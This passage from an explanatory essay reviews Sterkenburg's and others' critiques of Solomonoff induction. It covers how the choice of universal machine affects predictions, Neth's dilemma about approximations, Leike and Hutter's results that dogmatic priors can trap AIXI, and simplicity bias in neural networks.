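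Hutter claims that the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ give the best possible error bounds, up to a constant. Sterkenburg's 2017 paper also shows that we can write every Solomonoff–Levin predictor as a mixture whose weights have this property. The mixture with Hutter's weights is itself an effective source, so every such predictor already includes it as one of its hypotheses. If we split that hypothesis into its components and add their weights to the rest, the new weights are optimal in Hutter's sense, but the predictions are unchanged. The property therefore gives no reason to prefer one Solomonoff–Levin predictor to another.

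### The choice of machine

Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the machine. The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin discovered independently in the 1960s. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every sequence } x.$$

The proof is that $U$ can run any of $V$'s programs after reading an interpreter for $V$, and $V$ can do the same for $U$, so $c$ need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter. The probabilities $Q_U(x)$ and $Q_V(x)$ therefore never differ by more than a fixed factor.

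This is enough for many mathematical purposes. For example, the complexity of the first $t$ bits of a computable sequence stays bounded on every machine, while the complexity of $t$ coin tosses almost surely grows in proportion to $t$. But the constant can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Under A, the bits are fair coin tosses, and under B, which is true, they follow a particular pattern. Machine $U$ codes A in 10 bits and B in 110, while machine $V$ codes A in 110 and B in 10. Someone using $U$ starts with odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of A, or about $10^{30}$ to 1. Each observed bit had a probability of 1 under B and 1/2 under A, so it favours B by two to one, and it takes 100 observations to reach even odds. Someone using $V$ starts with odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 in favour of B.

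After 50 observations, the first person still treats the next bit as a coin toss, while the second is almost certain what it will be. At one observation a year, they would disagree for most of a century. Both follow Solomonoff's rule correctly, and the invariance theorem holds with a constant of at least 100. Replacing 110 with a million makes the disagreement last about a million observations.

In the thesis, Sterkenburg explains this by distinguishing two readings of the theorem. If we fix two machines and let the data grow, the difference in complexity becomes negligible compared with the length of the data. But if we fix the data and let the machine vary, the difference can be arbitrarily large. For any data $x$ and any continuation $y$, we can build a machine that prints $x$ followed by $y$ if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs $U$ on the rest of the input. On this machine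 $xy$ has a one-bit description, so after seeing $x$ the predictor assigns $y$ a probability of at least 1/2.

The obvious response is to allow only natural machines. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that the choice among these matters little, because they can simulate each other with short programs. But they concede that nobody has a formal definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to average out the choice by studying a random process in which universal machines keep emulating one another. He hoped to weight each machine by the long-run share of time the process spends on it, but no stable shares exist. He concluded that we cannot completely eliminate the dependence on the machine.

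A definition of naturalness would not be enough to support the argument for Occam's razor. The convergence theorem applies to every universal machine, including those built to favour an arbitrary $y$. Sterkenburg notes that advocates would need a stronger theorem that applies only to the natural machines.

### When different machines lead to the same predictions

Rathmanner and Hutter say that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that the predictions become independent of it as the data grow. Sterkenburg made a similar claim in 2016, when he called any two of these predictions "asymptotically equivalent". In an erratum included in his thesis, he calls this wording careless.

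If a computable source generates the data, both predictors converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and therefore to each other. But Sterkenburg uses Hutter and Muchnik's result to show that, whichever machine we start with, there is a second machine and an individual sequence for which this convergence fails.

Two predictors can keep assigning very different probabilities to whole sequences even when their predictions of the next bit converge. Suppose one gives a weight of 0.9 to the hypothesis that every bit is 0, and the other gives the same weight to the hypothesis that every bit is 1. If the data are all 0s, the first's probability for the data so far never falls below 0.9, while the second's is at most 0.1. Yet both become nearly certain that the next bit will be a 0.

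Carnap's methods also contain an arbitrary choice, but a less troublesome one. After $t$ bits with $k$ ones, a typical one of these methods gives a probability of $(k+\lambda/2)/(t+\lambda)$ that the next bit is 1, where $\lambda$ controls how slowly the method learns. Laplace's rule has $\lambda=2$. After a million bits, the predictions for $\lambda=2$ and $\lambda=100$ differ by less than 0.0001 on any sequence. This kind of guarantee does not extend to every pair of universal machines.

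### Is computability a mild assumption?

Li and Vitányi treat the condition on the source as mild. Rathmanner and Hutter call computability a reasonable assumption because every physical system we know of is computable. They also introduce one version of the predictor by supposing that a deterministic program generates the world. They write that the predictor can learn "assuming only some structure in the environment", without our specifying what kind.

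Rathmanner and Hutter reject the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible data sets. They object that such an average treats random data as no less likely than structured data, and they think experience shows that our world is highly structured. This objection concedes that the method assumes something. It is a sensible reason to use the predictor, but it relies on experience, so it doesn't solve Hume's problem.

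Rathmanner and Hutter's better reply to the worry about uncomputable sources uses the regret bound, which holds for any source. Suppose a coin's bias is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule is computable, and over a million tosses it loses at most about 20 bits more than someone who knows the bias. The loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of a program for the rule, up to a constant. So Solomonoff's predictor can do well on data from an uncomputable source, as long as some computable predictor does. This is a form of the optimality claim, and it does not ensure good predictions when every computable predictor does badly.

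The assumption of computability rules out very little, so we can infer very little from it about the next bit. "Always 1" is a computable sequence, and so is "1 for the first million bits, then always 0". After a million 1s, any preference between them comes from the weights, which depend on the machine. Goodman's problem of which pattern to project therefore becomes the problem of which machine to choose.

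### The machine as prior knowledge

In a 2009 paper that Sterkenburg quotes, Solomonoff recalled that he had long considered the dependence on the choice of machine "a serious flaw in the concept" and had looked for an objective machine. In his later writings he accepted the choice as an unavoidable and subjective way of putting prior information into the predictor. For example, a physicist might choose a machine on which the known laws of physics have short codes.

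Solomonoff's late view is coherent, and it makes the prior's dependence on the machine useful. But accepting it means giving up Hutter's claim that the prior is objective. Someone with no relevant knowledge still has to pick a machine, and the view provides no basis for choosing one.

Rathmanner and Hutter, who call the universal prior "completely objective", would rather put the knowledge into the data. If we place everything we already know, perhaps all of science, at the start of the sequence, the sequence is already long, and they expect the choice of machine to make little difference. But this reduces the disagreement only if the background knowledge favours one hypothesis over the other. In the example of A and B, a large body of facts that is equally probable under both would leave the odds at $2^{100}$ to 1.

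### Justification relative to assumptions

Sterkenburg instead proposes justifying learning methods relative to explicit assumptions. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), he and Peter Grünwald, one of his doctoral supervisors, develop this view for machine learning. They argue that many standard algorithms require the user to supply not only data but also a model, meaning a set of hypotheses to choose from. We can then prove that the algorithm will do about as well as the best hypothesis in the model, without claiming that the model suits every problem.

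Laplace's rule has a justification of this kind. On any sequence of $n$ bits, it loses at most $\log_2(n+1)$ bits more than the best fixed bias, even one chosen in hindsight. This is a good reason to use the rule if you think the order of the data doesn't matter, but a poor one if you suspect a pattern like 010101....

A justification like this doesn't answer Hume, because the assumptions remain undefended. Some philosophers doubt that it counts as a justification of induction, and Sterkenburg cites a 2025 paper by de Canson that criticizes the idea. But it does give us specific assumptions to debate. In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg says we should ask which kinds of data a method's assumptions are appropriate for. For Solomonoff's predictor, that means specifying the machine and explaining why we should expect the patterns that have short programs on it.

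## Solomonoff's predictor as an ideal for AIXI and machine learning

Even if nobody will ever run Solomonoff's predictor, advocates can still say that it defines perfect prediction, which real methods should try to approach. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online explainer from an effort to understand why learning machines favour simple solutions, calls the predictor "a general theoretical ideal" for predicting computable sequences.

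In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg takes this defence seriously and compares it to ideal epistemology, a branch of philosophy that looks for standards of rationality that no real reasoner could meet but that real reasoners can approximate. An approximation of Solomonoff's predictor might run only programs of up to 30 bits and stop each after a million steps, and it gets closer to the ideal as you raise these limits. Machine learning might then seem to be gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal as its computers get larger, and perhaps researchers ought to pursue that ideal deliberately.

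### What counts as an approximation

Sterkenburg first replies that for any computable method, we can find a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. For example, we can build a universal machine that imitates Laplace's rule of succession if its input starts with a 0, and imitates any other machine only after reading a thousand 1s. If we then ignore all codes longer than 999 bits, only Laplace's rule is left. We could therefore have described whatever methods researchers had invented as approximations of the ideal, so we learn nothing about the field by describing its methods this way. Some researchers may have had Solomonoff in mind as they worked, but Sterkenburg treats that as a question about their psychology.

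Whether Solomonoff's predictor is the right ideal for computable approximations is a separate question. Its status as an ideal rests on its universal reliability, and by Putnam's argument no computable approximation can be universally reliable, however generous its computational limits.

An advocate could fairly answer that approximations always fall short of an ideal, and that raising the limits on program length and running time still brings us closer. Sterkenburg accepts that it does, in a clear sense. But with fixed computing resources, we have to choose between running longer programs and running short ones for more steps, and also choose a machine to run them on. Universal reliability can't settle these choices, because the predictor has it on every machine. Any other reason for choosing will amount to a reason for expecting some patterns in the data and not others, which is an inductive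 assumption that the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Sterkenburg thinks the remaining advice is little more than to include as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" The advice is sound, because moving a thousandth of a mixture's weight to a new predictor raises your total loss by at most 0.002 bits. But this follows from the regret bound for any mixture, not just Solomonoff's.

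Sterkenburg argues that every predictor already favours simplicity by some measure, because we can turn its probabilities into a code that describes data of probability $p$ in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. In the code for Laplace's rule, a thousand 1s take about 10 bits, while a thousand alternating bits take about 1,005. Advocates would say that simpler hypotheses should get more weight, but this advice rules out no predictor until we say which code measures simplicity.

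### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that two standard defences of Solomonoff's predictor undermine each other. To the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of machine, advocates reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate. They also say that we can approximate the predictions, even though they are uncomputable. Neth grants both replies for the sake of argument, but points out that the approximations need not converge.

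Solomonoff–Levin predictors, which Neth rescales so that their probabilities add up to 1, converge on one another with probability 1 because they give probability zero to the same events. Computable predictors need not give probability zero to the same events, since by Putnam's argument each gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, and another may give that sequence a positive probability.

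Suppose approximation P treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while approximation Q divides its weight equally between fair coin tosses and the hypothesis that every bit is 0. If the data are all 0s, Q's probability that the next bit is 0 soon approaches 1, while P's stays at 1/2. Q's probability that all future bits will be 0s also approaches 1, while P's is always zero. Before seeing any data, Q gives a probability of 1/2 to ending up in this total disagreement with P. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that generalizes the example. If one predictor gives a positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give a positive probability to the same evidence completely polarizing them.

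Such a disagreement can arise from approximating predictors for different machines, or the same predictor in different ways. We could prevent it by accepting only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But then they would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, even though Solomonoff's predictor was supposed to learn every computable pattern.

A referee suggested to Neth that someone could hold the uncomputable probabilities as their real beliefs and use approximations only to calculate and report them. Neth agrees that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a person or computer can have an uncomputable prior, because physical systems seem able to represent and act on only computable ones.

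The argument removes the guarantee that two sensible approximations will agree on real data, though it doesn't imply that they will disagree. This matters for those who call the prior objective and rely on convergence to defend that claim. Neth adds that it is no great problem for Bayesians who already regard the prior as a personal starting point.

### From prediction to action

Sterkenburg's arguments concern prediction. He notes in his thesis that his setting leaves out active data-gathering, which belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's rule to such agents, and the strongest objections to AIXI come from Hutter and his co-author Jan Leike.

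In each round, an agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. An environment $\nu$ gives a probability to each sequence $e$ of observations and rewards, given the actions $a$. AIXI uses a mixture of all semi-computable environments,

$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e \,\|\, a),$$

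with positive weights that depend on the choice of universal machine. The value $V^\pi_\xi$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if $\xi$ describes the world, where rewards in the distant future count for less and less. AIXI is the policy with the highest value:

$$\pi^*_\xi = \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi.$$

AIXI weights these environments by the prior, updates the weights on what it has seen, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward.

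Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is incomputable, uses a mixture that is a semi-measure, and depends on the choice of universal machine. It also inherits a form of convergence. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the truth. But this holds only for the policy it follows, and AIXI may remain wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

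### Priors that lock the agent in

Leike and Hutter show how much damage this can do. For any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, all its later rewards are zero, which they call "going to hell". They then form a new mixture that gives this environment a weight of $1/2$ and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, for some small $\varepsilon$. The result is still a universal mixture, so it corresponds to a legitimate choice of prior, which they call the dogmatic prior.

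Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, that the agent has two levers, and that $\pi$ is to pull lever A every time. Lever A gives an average reward of 0.1 and lever B gives 0.9. The agent starts about 99% confident that pulling B leads to hell. Pulling A can't change this, even after a million pulls, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about A. Even if the agent assigned the remaining 1% to B giving the maximum reward, the expected value of pulling B would be less than 0.01. AIXI never pulls B as long as it expects more than that from A.

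A predictor would recover from the same prior. If somebody else chose the levers and the predictor only had to forecast the results, the regret bound implies that the distorted weights would add less than 8 bits to its total log loss. The first reward from B would refute the hypothesis of hell. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior leads it to avoid an action, it may never collect the evidence that would correct the prior.

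The problem can even make AIXI predict badly. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for $\pi$, AIXI follows $\pi$ and does worse than random guessing. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, it predicts well, because the threat of future punishment no longer affects its choices.

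Leike and Hutter also construct a prior for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps that makes all policies equally good. Its machine reads $m$ random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so no action has any predictable effect.

The obvious objection is that these machines are unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, and hope their examples will help others find a natural one. One could allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translation programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. A small constant in the invariance theorem also gives an agent little protection, since the bad machine in the lever example needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the original.

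Restricting the class of environments doesn't help much either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture, by pairing each environment with a near-copy that punishes deviations from $\pi$. Leike and Hutter mention an exception. If the agent can always return to any state of its environment and plans further and further ahead, it eventually acts optimally. But an agent limited to such environments is no longer universal.

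### What happens to AIXI's claims of optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by the reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In the notation above, the score is $V^\pi_\xi$ at the start. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, provided the test uses the same machine as AIXI.

Choosing a different machine can reverse the ranking. Suppose AIXI's first action is to press a red button. We can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight in the test to an environment where pressing the red button first means zero reward forever, and any other first action means full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every policy that starts differently scores close to 1. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can come arbitrarily close to the top score on some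 machine. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property. Any policy and a rival must act differently at some point, and there is a computable environment that from then on gives full reward to the first policy and none to the rival. The rival therefore can't do at least as well in every environment.

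They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to a choice of machine, though they allow that it may serve as a gold standard for AI. This dependence makes Sterkenburg's question of which machine to use more urgent for anyone hoping to build an approximation of AIXI. Two predictors that start from different machines will tend to agree if the source is computable, but two AIXI agents that start from different machines may behave differently forever.

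An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding a method such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. In the lever example, it would disregard the threat of hell about one time in a hundred and try B. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which also explores, approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whichever machine is used. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also note that an agent can meet this standard of optimality by falling into an inescapable trap, where even the best policy earns almost nothing.

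### In defence of AIXI

A defender of AIXI can accept all these theorems and deny that they reveal a defect. On this view, the choice of machine encodes knowledge, because what is simple depends on the language used to describe it. An agent that believes an action will probably ruin it is right not to try it. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so people can correct its mistakes by giving it a suitable history. In the lever example, one record of B paying out would be enough. Real agents with limited computing power can't match AIXI, but it remains useful as the limit they approach.

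This is a reasonable account of what a Bayesian agent should do given its prior. Accepting it also means giving up the idea that the prior is neutral, as Solomonoff did in his later writings. The proposed correction requires a teacher who already knows which of the harms the agent expects will not happen. If AIXI is a limit, each machine gives a different one, so we still need a reason to approach one rather than another.

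This defence answers Leike and Hutter's results, and few people have replied directly to Sterkenburg. Neth builds on his work and does not dispute it. *New Philosophical Work on Solomonoff Induction*, a short LessWrong forum discussion of the 2016 paper, contains no developed rebuttal. Several commenters defend Occam's razor by arguing that any prior must give most complex hypotheses tiny weights, though one of them adds that particular complex hypotheses can still be highly probable. Another commenter is amazed that science made progress before anyone had a rigorous theory of induction. The original poster replies that algorithmic information theory has had little effect on scientific practice, which suggests that science doesn't need such a theory.

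### Simplicity in neural networks

Solomonoff's ideal has a new use in deep learning. Neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data in countless ways, yet they tend to find solutions that also work on new data. This has been hard to explain with classical learning theory. Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) that the networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions, and that real data tend to be simple in the same way.

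Sterkenburg discusses the paper at the end of the 2026 chapter. The paper studies networks that learn Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return a single bit. Seven input bits give 128 possible inputs, so we can write each function as a list of 128 outputs, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions. A network with randomly chosen parameters computes one of them. The probability $P(f)$ that it computes $f$ acts as a prior, since it measures the network's bias towards $f$ before it has seen any data.

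Mingard and his co-authors found that this prior strongly favours simple functions and changes little when they draw the parameters from a different distribution. They measured a function's complexity $\tilde K(f)$ with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated stretches. The probabilities roughly follow $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, so a function 20 bits more complex is about a million times less likely. Other measures of complexity gave similar results.

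They treat $\tilde K$ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and see an "interesting qualitative similarity" to Solomonoff induction. In both cases, every hypothesis is possible in principle, and simpler ones are exponentially more likely. They suggest that the formal arguments for Solomonoff induction's optimality might be worth exploring.

Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting and possibly significant, and acknowledges that the paper describes the connection to Solomonoff in cautious terms. But he doubts that the connection explains anything. The network's prior resembles the one that belongs to a particular compression method. Every computable prior belongs to some compression method, and the theorems about Solomonoff's predictor don't apply to any of these priors.

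A sequence can also be simple in one of these senses but not the other. A short program prints the binary digits of π, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low, but they contain no obvious repetition that a Lempel–Ziv method could exploit. A learner that favours one kind of simplicity may therefore miss patterns that are simple in the other sense.

Sterkenburg treats identifying the network's bias as only a starting point for asking which kinds of data that bias suits. This doesn't conflict with Mingard and his co-authors' main explanation, which depends on the bias matching real data and would work just as well without Solomonoff. In a footnote, Sterkenburg wonders whether the references to Solomonoff are just "decorative prose". He takes the phrase from a 2025 preprint by Keinath-Esmail and Louis. Louis also co-wrote the paper on neural networks.
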